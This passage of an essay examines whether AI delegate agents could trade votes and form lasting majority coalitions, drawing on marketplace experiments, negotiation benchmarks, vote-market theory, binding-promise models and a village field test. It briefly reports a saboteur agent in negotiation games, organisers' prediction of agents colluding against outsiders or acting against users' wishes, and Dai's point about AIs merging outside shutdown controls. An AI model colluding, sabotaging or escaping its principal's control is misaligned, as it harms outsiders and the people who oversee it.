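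Krishnan and Imas attribute the failure of barter to the number of possible negotiations, but eight agents form only 28 pairs. If each good has one owner and one taker, the solution is also easy to compute. A planner with full information could start with any agent, go to the owner of the good it wants, then to the owner of the good *that* agent wants, and continue until it returns to the first agent. Each agent in this loop can then give its good to the agent that wants it. This takes only a few lines of code, so the planner's poor result probably reflects the language models or the set-up more than a need for money. Krishnan and Imas compare the planner's result to the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that planners lack the knowledge scattered among individuals, but this planner was supposed to know everything.

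Agents may also have been reluctant to trade. Krishnan's *Homo Agenticus*, a list of lessons from May 2026, describes them as preferring to finish work alone rather than "trade, ask, negotiate, or wait". The list repeats the claim that barter does not scale but gives no new results. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with later models by early December 2026, so it is unclear how much of the failure remains.

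The exchange added both money and a central meeting place, and the experiment didn't test money without a central meeting place, so it can't separate their effects.

### Sixty-nine agents with money

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes close to that missing arrangement. In December 2025 the company ran a marketplace for 69 of its employees, each with a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. Software gave the agents turns at random but did not set prices or match buyers with sellers.

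The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the real goods. So agents with money can find trading partners without a central exchange, even in a group several times larger than those in which barter failed. But most of the listed items went unsold, and Anthropic did not estimate how many worthwhile trades the agents missed.

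Anthropic also ran three copies of the market that did not lead to real exchanges. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that the Stanford class used.

| Measure | Result with Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
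| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness of deals, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 compared with 4.06 |

The stronger model made a substantial difference relative to the median price of $12, but people barely noticed it. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If they had all chosen at random, at least 17 would have preferred Opus about one time in six. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect.

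The participants were colleagues who had volunteered for a friendly market, and strangers might exploit a weak agent more. Principals would probably find it even harder to notice that their agent had traded votes badly, because votes have no prices to compare.

### Why a vote is harder to price than a bicycle

In Project Deal, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The buyer could use the bicycle no matter who owned other bicycles, whereas the value of a vote depends on who holds the other votes. Casella and Macé explain that a market for votes therefore has no ordinary equilibrium, that is, no price at which people want to buy exactly as many votes as others want to sell.

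In one example, Ann and Alex prefer outcome A, which is worth 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex. Bob prefers outcome B, which is worth 30 to him. Bob needs only one more vote for a majority, so he never wants to buy two.

| Price of a vote | Votes Bob wants | Votes for sale |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Between 10 and 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Between 12 and 30 | 1 | 2 |
| Above 30 | 0 | 3 |

At a price between 10 and 12, only Alex would sell at first. But once Alex sells, Bob has a majority and Ann's vote is worthless, so Ann wants to sell too. No price makes supply equal demand, even though all three would gain if Bob bought both votes for 13 each.

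Theorists can restore a kind of equilibrium by letting people choose at random between buying and selling, so that supply matches demand on average. In one such model, everyone except the two people who care most offers to sell. Whenever votes change hands, one person ends up with a majority of all the votes. In a large enough electorate, the outcome is worse on average than under ordinary majority rule. If everyone knows which side is the minority, the minority wins too often, and its chance of winning approaches one half as the electorate grows, however small its share of the voters. Laboratory experiments support these models.

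Those models cover a single decision. If there were many issues, a delegate agent with a fixed number of tokens could not buy a majority on all of them, which may limit the harm. But tokens would still make it easier for one determined principal to control the issue they cared about most.

### Who runs the clearing house

A central organiser can prevent some of these bad trades. In a model that Casella and Macé describe, a floor manager sets prices, collects offers and completes a trade only if every member of the majority agrees to sell. Trades then leave nobody worse off, but this veto also blocks some that would benefit the group overall. Suppose two opponents would each lose 4 if a proposal passed, while its three supporters would gain 1, 1 and 5. Defeating it would be slightly better for the group, because the losses total 8 and the gains total 7. But the manager divides the payment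 equally among the supporters, so the opponents would have to pay 15 to give the third supporter 5, which is more than the 8 they would save.

Private information also causes worthwhile trades to fail. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for a good, no voluntary arrangement can generally secure every worthwhile trade between them without an outside subsidy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of trading systems, applies this theorem to agents that negotiate in pairs and concludes that some central mechanism is needed to recover the lost trades. But the theorem also applies to central mechanisms when only two people trade. A clearing house does better mainly because it brings many traders together, which gives each of them less power over the price.

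*Artificial Institutions* (2026) describes an experiment that gives language-model traders the same values and costs under five different rules of exchange. It predicts that central clearing should do well because it pairs the buyers who value a good most with the sellers who can supply it at the lowest cost. Under random pairing, two traders who suit each other can end up with other partners.

Agents in a large electorate may therefore need a clearing house to build wide packages of votes. Its operator would set the agenda and decide which deals took precedence when several needed the same vote. Even one rule can matter a lot. The floor manager's veto, for example, protects a majority that a single buyer could overrule in an open market.

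Tokens help with the first step of the conjecture, finding trades, but they may weaken the third and fourth. A coastal owner who sold a vote on irrigation for tokens could use them to buy a vote against the rent cap from anyone. The owner would not need a package and would have no continuing tie to the inland tenants. Outsiders with tokens could also simply offer them to members of a coalition. A clearing house that computed packages without tokens would be more likely to produce the kind of coalition the conjecture describes.

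### Negotiating several issues at once

Sarker and colleagues ran five-party games with 1,024 possible packages each. In every game, at least one package gave all four honest parties their minimum or better, and they could pass it without the saboteur. With a reasoning step, the models differed greatly in how often they reached agreement.

| Model | Games ending in agreement | Rate of agreements below some party's minimum |
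|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 47.0% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 41.5% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash nearly always reached an acceptable package, so some language models can already handle five issues at once. But the saboteur ran on the same model as the other parties, so a high score may partly reflect weak sabotage. The Gemini and Grok agents failed largely because they held out for better deals. Their hard bargainers rejected 72 and 81 per cent of the offers that met their own minimum.

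Ordinary software may do some of this work better than language models. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) had language models and purpose-built programs negotiate freight prices. The nine language models, all fairly small, lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs by a statistically significant margin and won none. Price was the only issue, so this is weak evidence about deals that cover several issues, but it suggests that a delegate agent should leave the calculations to specialised software.

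The tournament also shows a risk for agents that practise only one-to-one negotiation. One program that had learned from isolated negotiations found a customer 62 per cent of the time when it played a carrier in a balanced market. When customers became scarce and carriers had to compete for them, it found one only 16 per cent of the time. Members of a majority coalition can likewise choose their partners, so an agent that bargains well one to one may be left out.

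### A mediator that both sides can trust

An agent that reveals its principal's priorities makes a good package easier to find, but it also gives the other side an advantage. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a way to avoid this trade-off with 344 people, who negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. Half the pairs kept their original deal. For the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence after they had agreed, then drafted a revised package that replaced the original deal only if both sides accepted it.

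Pairs adopted the revised package 87 per cent of the time. The revision rarely changed the price but added other terms that people almost never included on their own. Participants with the mediator rated their satisfaction 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. Some of that difference may come from the extra attention of being interviewed, which the other group did not receive.

The timing probably mattered. A buyer who needs the domain for an imminent launch will hide the deadline while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could use it to charge more. Once the price is settled, mentioning the deadline can only help, and the seller may also want a quick sale. Older software tools that suggested improvements after a deal did much worse. In one large study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient agreement improved it, partly because they had to reopen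 the negotiation themselves.

Delegate agents could follow the same order by first agreeing on a simple vote swap and then asking a mediator to add more issues. This would be a practical way to build the wide packages that the conjecture requires. But a domain sale affects only the buyer and the seller, whereas two blocs of voters could accept an addition that harms a third.

### Compromises written by a language model

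A mediator can also build a majority around one text, without trading. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes an algorithm for this in which each agent starts alone, with a sentence that states its ideal policy.

1. Software converts each sentence into a list of 512 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two sentences is √(2 − 2cos θ), where θ is the angle between their lists. It is 0 if the lists point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions.
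2. The mediator chooses two groups and averages their positions, giving the larger group more weight.
3. A language model writes ten sentences that combine the two groups' texts. The mediator proposes the one closest to the average.
4. Each member of the two groups votes yes if the proposal is closer to their ideal than the status quo is.
5. Those who vote yes form a new group around the proposal. In a stricter version, members can leave their old group only if enough of it approves.
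6. The process stops when one group contains a majority. Otherwise the mediator chooses two groups and tries again.

Briman and colleagues simulated this with 10 to 1,000 agents, using GPT-3.5 to write the agents' ideal sentences about global warming. The mediator took about five rounds on average to find a majority when it chose from ten sentences, 7.5 when it asked for only one, and 42 when it proposed a random sentence.

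The result also depended on whether the mediator was set to favour groups near the centre of opinion or groups far from it. Favouring distant groups produced compromises further from their members' ideals. An operator could use such a setting to influence the outcome without writing any of the text.

*Coalition Formation Demo*, a public version of the method, states that everyone in the winning coalition "genuinely prefers" the result to the status quo. This is true only if members like similar sentences equally. "Tax carbon heavily" and "never tax carbon heavily" share most of their words, so software may treat them as similar. Briman and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for every subject.

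Their worked example has three agents, A, B and C, whose ideal texts are at distances 9, 6 and 8 from the status quo. B and C form a majority by agreeing on a text at distance 1 from each of their ideals. A is left out of the agreement but still benefits, because the new text is 4 from its ideal instead of 9. The earlier vote trades made outsiders worse off, and a compromise can too if they like the status quo.

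The algorithm stops there, but real agents might continue. A could propose B's ideal text, which is 3 from A's own. A and B, who form a majority, would both prefer it to the compromise. No later proposal could defeat B's text, because B would oppose any change and no change could benefit both A and C. Their ideals are 5 apart, so no text can be both closer than 3 to A's and closer than 2 to C's. B's text is therefore a Condorcet winner, and it would stay in place without any promises. This works because B lies directly between the other two, as a middle voter does on a left–right scale. Opinions spread over many cross-cutting issues rarely have such a midpoint.

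### Splitting the difference or trading

Meeting halfway can leave both sides worse off than a trade across issues. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a design for testing negotiating agents, gives an example in which two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. The first agent values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the second has the opposite values. The last column applies straight-line distance to this example, treating each agent's ideal as getting all 200 units.

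| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Distance from each agent's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues equally | 150 | 150 | 300 | 71 |
| Agent 1 takes all of A, agent 2 all of B | 200 | 200 | 400 | 100 |

Both agents do better by trading, but the distance measure ranks the equal split first for both. It counts a unit of A and a unit of B equally, so it leaves out the difference in intensity that makes the trade worthwhile. A mediator that relied on such a measure would steer people away from vote trading even when it would benefit them.

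To find the trade, a mediator would have to know how much each person cares about each issue. The mediator in Yang and Nyarko's experiment tried to learn this through private interviews.

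## Personal AI advocates and the problem of binding promises

Yang and Nyarko's mediator had one interview to learn what each person cared about. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, imagines a "personal advocate", an AI agent that would keep learning this from its user's daily life. It would learn, for example, that its user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, and could use such knowledge to bargain with millions of other agents.

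The idea builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, because the parties have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce the result. Economists call these burdens *transaction costs*, and Krier thinks agents could remove most of them.

### A price for diesel fumes

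Krier's fullest example concerns a family whose child has asthma. The family's agent announces a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and the neighbours' agents announce prices of their own. A delivery company's agent compares the total with the cost of a detour. If the detour costs more, the company pays the residents a "clean air fee" and the truck drives through. Otherwise the truck takes the detour. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest route to hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero or pay to clear the road. Software would hold the money until both sides had done their part, and a court would deal with a company that refused to pay.

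Suppose ten households would each accept 20 cents to let a diesel truck drive past, and a detour would cost the truck's operator $3. The operator pays the households $2 in total and drives through. If one family, whose child has asthma, raises its price to $2, the total rises to $3.80 and the operator takes the detour. A majority vote on a diesel ban would not have let one household's strong preference change the result.

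### Bargaining clubs and instant coalitions

Bargaining is harder when one person can block a deal. A developer who needs every homeowner's consent may face an owner who demands an absurd price. Krier suggests the owners form a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same price. Krier argues that owners would then have no reason to exaggerate.

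This is not true of every owner if all must accept the price. Suppose nine owners would take $10,000 and the tenth would take $20,000. The common price has to be $20,000 each, for a total of $200,000. If the tenth owner guesses that the developer would pay $400,000, they can double the payment by claiming a minimum of $40,000. The club could prevent this by ignoring its most demanding member, but it would then bind someone who had not agreed.

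Krier adds two safeguards. Owners would regularly pay a tax on the price they claimed, so exaggeration would cost them money. A coalition that blocked a project would also have to compensate the people who would have benefited from it.

Agents could also form coalitions almost instantly. In another of Krier's examples, a factory proposes to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents jointly name one price for accepting the pollution. This would give scattered residents some of the bargaining power that a large company already has.

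Krier would use money for commercial questions, such as delivery routes, and equal votes for community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood. The two may be hard to keep apart. In Krier's own example, a developer wants to put an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood, and money settles the matter.

### Deals that cover people who never agreed

The truck deal covers one issue, and everyone on the street can name a price, whereas a majority package covers several issues and applies even to people who opposed all of it. In the cross-cutting district of 100 voters, the 36 coastal tenants lose on both questions under the package of irrigation and no rent cap. Their agents never agreed to it, and Krier does not say whether a majority using equal votes would owe the tenants anything.

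Krier accepts that better coordination could let minorities hold majorities hostage, and says preventing this would take "clever mechanisms". Suppose two opposing camps have 45 votes each and a bloc of ten holds the balance. If the ten agents commit to voting together, they can block every bill until they get what they want. A majority could use the same tools against a minority without having to wait until its votes were needed.

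In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) use economics to examine how agents may change markets. They agree with Krier that agents can make it much easier to learn what people want and enforce commitments. But they warn that if everyone uses agents, the result can be poor even when each person has a good reason to use one. For example, agents that make applying for jobs nearly effortless may flood employers with applications and make it harder to choose the right candidate. Vote trading has the same weakness, because some of the harm from a trade falls on people outside it.

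Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to be more patient than people. Human negotiators want to finish because their time is scarce, but an agent can keep many negotiations open for as long as it has computing power. Krier, by contrast, expects agents to settle into stable arrangements on most issues because constant renegotiation uses too much computing. If Shahidi and colleagues are right, coalition members will constantly receive offers from outsiders, and a coalition will last only if something stops its members from accepting.

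### Power that cannot tie its own hands

The *political Coase theorem* applies Coase's reasoning to government. It holds that people who can bargain freely should agree on efficient policies whoever has power. The economist Daron Acemoglu objects that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later, because no higher authority can enforce the promise.

Suppose the majority behind the irrigation package offers the coastal tenants a yearly payment if they stop campaigning against it. Once the campaign has ended, the majority can cancel the payment. The tenants foresee this and refuse, even if the deal would leave everyone better off. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment that supports the objection. Groups did better when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when some players had more ways to do so than others.

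Krier replies that open negotiation would make broken promises more visible and therefore more damaging to politicians. AI systems could also audit public spending, watch for corruption and settle disputes. This is a good answer to secret theft or bribery, but a weaker one to a majority that breaks its promise openly and legally, because an audit would only tell voters what they already knew.

Acemoglu's objection also counts against the conjecture that agents could build a lasting majority. If a majority can repeal any law, a coalition can't guarantee its members that the package they agreed to will survive later votes. The coalition needs a means of enforcement that later majorities can't easily overrule, such as a constitution that is hard to amend or computer code outside the government's control. Krier leaves enforcement to the state, which in a democracy answers to the current majority.

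### Votes cast by code

In the Stanford exercise, software cast each vote that an agent had promised. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) analyses a similar device, the *smart contract*, a program that commits its owner to a course of action. It shows that giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to making that player a *Stackelberg leader*, who moves first while the others respond.

A coalition member whose vote is under such a contract can't accept an outsider's offer, however good. But this works only if the code controls the actual vote, which it could on a platform like Stanford's but not in an election where people mark secret ballots.

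The contract must also identify every vote it covers. This is easy for three proposals in one afternoon and much harder for a coalition meant to last ten years, because nobody has yet written most of the bills it will vote on. The members could promise to vote however the coalition's leaders decide, much as party members often do, but they would then be bound to support measures they had not seen when they made the promise.

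Some evidence suggests that contracts help language models cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026) tested four ways of getting agents to cooperate in *social dilemmas*, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone would do better if all cooperated. Recent models consistently acted selfishly when they played only once. Contracts that attached payments to results and mediators who could make decisions for the players worked best. Repeated play helped much less when agents kept changing partners.

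The last result matters for large electorates, where agents that rarely meet the same partner twice would have little reason to protect a relationship. In Congress, the prospect of future deals may help keep rural and urban members cooperating. *CoopEval* tests agents in social dilemmas, where cooperation benefits all the players, so it does not show whether they would keep a pact that harmed outsiders.

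### Promises that depend on the result

Members of a coalition can also bind themselves without giving up control of their votes. Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, study a committee that votes on one reform. Before the vote, members may promise one another money or favours, and each promise is owed either only if the reform passes or only if it fails. Each member then votes for whichever result is better for them.

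In the example below, the reform needs two of three votes. The payoffs in the first row come from Lazrak and Zhang, and the other two rows show how promises could change them.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform passes, no promises | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Member 1 pays member 2 to help defeat it | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Reform passes, members 2 and 3 each pay member 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

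Without promises, member 1 can buy member 2's vote and defeat a reform that benefits the committee as a whole. Members 2 and 3 can prevent this by each promising member 1 a payment of 1 if the reform passes. Member 1 then loses only 1 from the reform and would have to offer more than 1 to change either of the other members' votes.

The promises must be hard to withdraw. If member 2's promise stands, member 3 can cancel its own and gain 1, because the reform still has two votes. Member 2 has the same incentive. If both cancel, member 1 can buy a vote again. Lazrak and Zhang prove that no set of promises is stable in this example if members can withdraw them unilaterally. In their model, stable promises always exist if withdrawing a promise requires the recipient's consent.

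Supporters may even have to pay one another. In another of their examples, a reform needs three of four votes and is worth −5, 1, 2 and 10 to members 1 through 4. Member 1 could pay member 2 slightly more than 1 to vote no. Member 4 can prevent this by promising 3 to member 1 and 1 to member 2, which changes the payoffs to −2, 2, 2 and 6.

Under Lazrak and Zhang's general rule, a reform is safe if no group large enough to defeat it would gain in total by doing so. If a package does the committee as a whole more harm than good, the members together would gain by dropping it, so no set of promises can make it safe. In this model, outcome-dependent promises can therefore stop outsiders from breaking up a good package without also protecting harmful ones.

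The model assumes that members know one another's payoffs, can pay what they promise and can organise any group they like. It also covers only one decision, so it doesn't show whether a coalition would survive a new proposal next year. In the model, only committee members can make offers. In practice, a wealthy company with no vote could outbid them, and 36 poor tenants might be unable to afford a change they valued highly.

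*Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) allows more than two options. Its strongest results are for a consensus rule, under which an option wins only if everyone ranks it first, and otherwise the group gets a default. In the paper's example, five agents can choose a new plan or keep the default.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Total |
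|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| New plan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| New plan with payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Agent 5 promises 2 to agent 1 and 1 each to agents 3 and 4 if the new plan wins. Nobody is then worse off than under the default, so all five can support the plan. If agent 5 withdrew a payment before the vote, the agent who lost it would block the plan. Kavner proves that a stable arrangement of this kind always exists under consensus, that it always leads to an option with the highest total value, and that a simple algorithm can find such an arrangement.

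Consensus leaves nobody outside the agreement, so it also rules out the majority coalitions that the conjecture describes. For other voting rules, Kavner gives a test that rules out some deals that could break an agreement, but doesn't guarantee that a stable agreement exists. Kavner also notes that people may refuse a deal that benefits them. For example, someone may refuse a plan worth 1 to them and 1,000 to their partner, and hold out for one worth 2 to them and 100 to their partner.

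### Merging instead of promising

Agents might avoid the problem of broken promises by merging into one agent. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing list message, Dai (2008) compares two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with information each hides from the other. A merger avoids some of these difficulties but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working for the owners. Dai suggests that this drawback might matter much less to AIs, which could create a new AI to serve both their goals.

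Suppose a coastal owner values the harbour at 1 and the absence of a rent cap at 3, while an inland tenant values irrigation at 3 and the cap at 1. A merged agent that adds up their gains scores irrigation without a cap at 6, 3 for each person. An outsider then offers the harbour and no cap. Acting alone, the owner would accept, because their payoff would rise from 3 to 4. The merged agent refuses, because the tenant's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 and the total from 6 to 4.

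Merging therefore stops offers that help one member but harm another more. It doesn't stop an offer that raises the members' total benefit, such as a large payment that the two could share. Merging also assumes that each agent has a clear set of goals that others can inspect and combine. Today's language models instead have only instructions, notes about their users and habits from training.

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai pointed out that an AI that people can shut down or change seemingly can't merge with one that lacks the same controls. A delegate agent is supposed to remain under its principal's control, so it would be a poor candidate for a permanent merger.

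### Who signs first

Any group of voters can use these tools, including the people a coalition leaves out. Suppose again that everyone in the cross-cutting district who wins one question and loses the other cares more about the one they lose. Then three different majorities could each sign a binding pact.

| Pact | Who signs | Votes | Who loses both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation, no rent cap | Inland voters and coastal owners | 64 | 36 coastal tenants |
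| Harbour, no rent cap | All coastal voters | 60 | 24 inland tenants |
| Harbour and rent cap | All tenants | 60 | 16 inland owners |

These three outcomes form the district's majority cycle, which could go on indefinitely without binding promises. If promises can't be broken, the district keeps whichever pact first collects enough signatures. Which pact is first may have little to do with which is best for the district.

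This gives agents a reason to sign quickly. The coastal owners would do best under the second pact, which gives them the harbour without a rent cap. But if they wait for it, the tenants may sign the third pact and impose the cap. The owners' agents may therefore accept the first pact before looking for anything better.

Outsiders can also commit themselves in advance. The coastal tenants' agents might publish an unbreakable contract that commits them to oppose the coastal owners on every future question if the owners sign the irrigation pact. This could deter the owners, but only if they see it before they sign. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) shows that such sequences of commitments can change the equilibrium of a game with one buyer and several other players. On a voting platform, whoever sets the order in which contracts take effect would have considerable power.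 A waiting period before any pact became final would reduce the advantage of signing first.

### Principals who change their minds

A pact between agents is only as binding as the rules that stop their principals from leaving it. Once the package has passed, a coastal owner who no longer fears a rent cap may tell the agent to vote for the harbour. If the agent refuses, the owner can replace it. A platform that always allowed this would protect principals' freedom, but its coalitions would be no more binding than ordinary promises.

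A platform could instead let people leave if they forfeit a deposit. Suppose each of the 64 voters in the irrigation pact has paid one. The 36 coastal tenants need 15 more votes to reverse the package. If the package costs each tenant L, the tenants together would pay up to 36L to reverse it, or 2.4L for each of those 15 votes. The deposit would have to exceed 2.4L to keep those voters in the pact, ignoring what they would gain or lose from the reversal.

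A smaller coalition would need a much larger deposit. If it had only 51 members, the 49 outsiders would need to win over only two and could offer each up to 24.5L. Few people would risk that much on an agent's judgment, especially after the errors in the Stanford exercise. Deposits might therefore hold together a broad coalition that does outsiders little harm, but would probably fail with a narrow one that harms them a lot.

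The law could also make principals keep every promise their agents made. Lawmakers would then have to decide how long a promise could last and whether people could sign away their votes at all. Krier accepts that the state should set absolute limits on what agents may do, though the limits discussed in the essay concern crimes and catastrophes rather than voting pacts.

### A month in a village

According to Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world*, Krier's essay helped inspire the June 2026 California field test in which residents used AI personas to divide a $10,000 fund. The wider experiment gave residents 239 personal agents that could manage their schedules and negotiate with one another.

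In predictions published beforehand, the organisers expected agents to start trading time slots, access to venues and support in community decisions (Edge Esmeralda, 2026). They also expected some agents to adopt strategies their users would not approve, perhaps including collusion against outsiders. This would have come close to testing the conjecture in a real community.

The results published in July are mostly about introductions between residents. The agents held 11,593 negotiations over possible introductions, 82 per cent of which ended within two exchanges. The system identified 9,688 possible connections, showed people 572 of them and led to 147 conversations. Cosmos Institute reports no vote trades and no lasting coalitions. The organisers planned to release a formal report and the data by September, but neither appears to have come out by early December 2026.

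One failure fits the economists' warning about agents that leave others worse off. The agents used up a shared supply of computing credits while each was serving its own user, and they didn't need to collude to do so.

Agents also helped people find others who wanted the same thing. One resident's agent told other agents that its user wanted to organise a trip to the coast, and a group eventually formed. Cosmos Institute suggests that agents could also arrange *conditional commitments*, promises that take effect only if enough other people make them. For example, someone might agree to move to a new town if 100 others would. These promises could also help build a voting coalition. Each of 51 people could agree to join only if the other 50 did, so nobody would have to commit before the others.

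The timing of the introductions suggests how much human approval could slow such a coalition. When two agents agreed on an introduction, they typically negotiated for 4.9 seconds. Getting from a match to both people's approval typically took 20 hours. If people had to approve each voting pact, outsiders would have time to make a better offer before the pact became binding.
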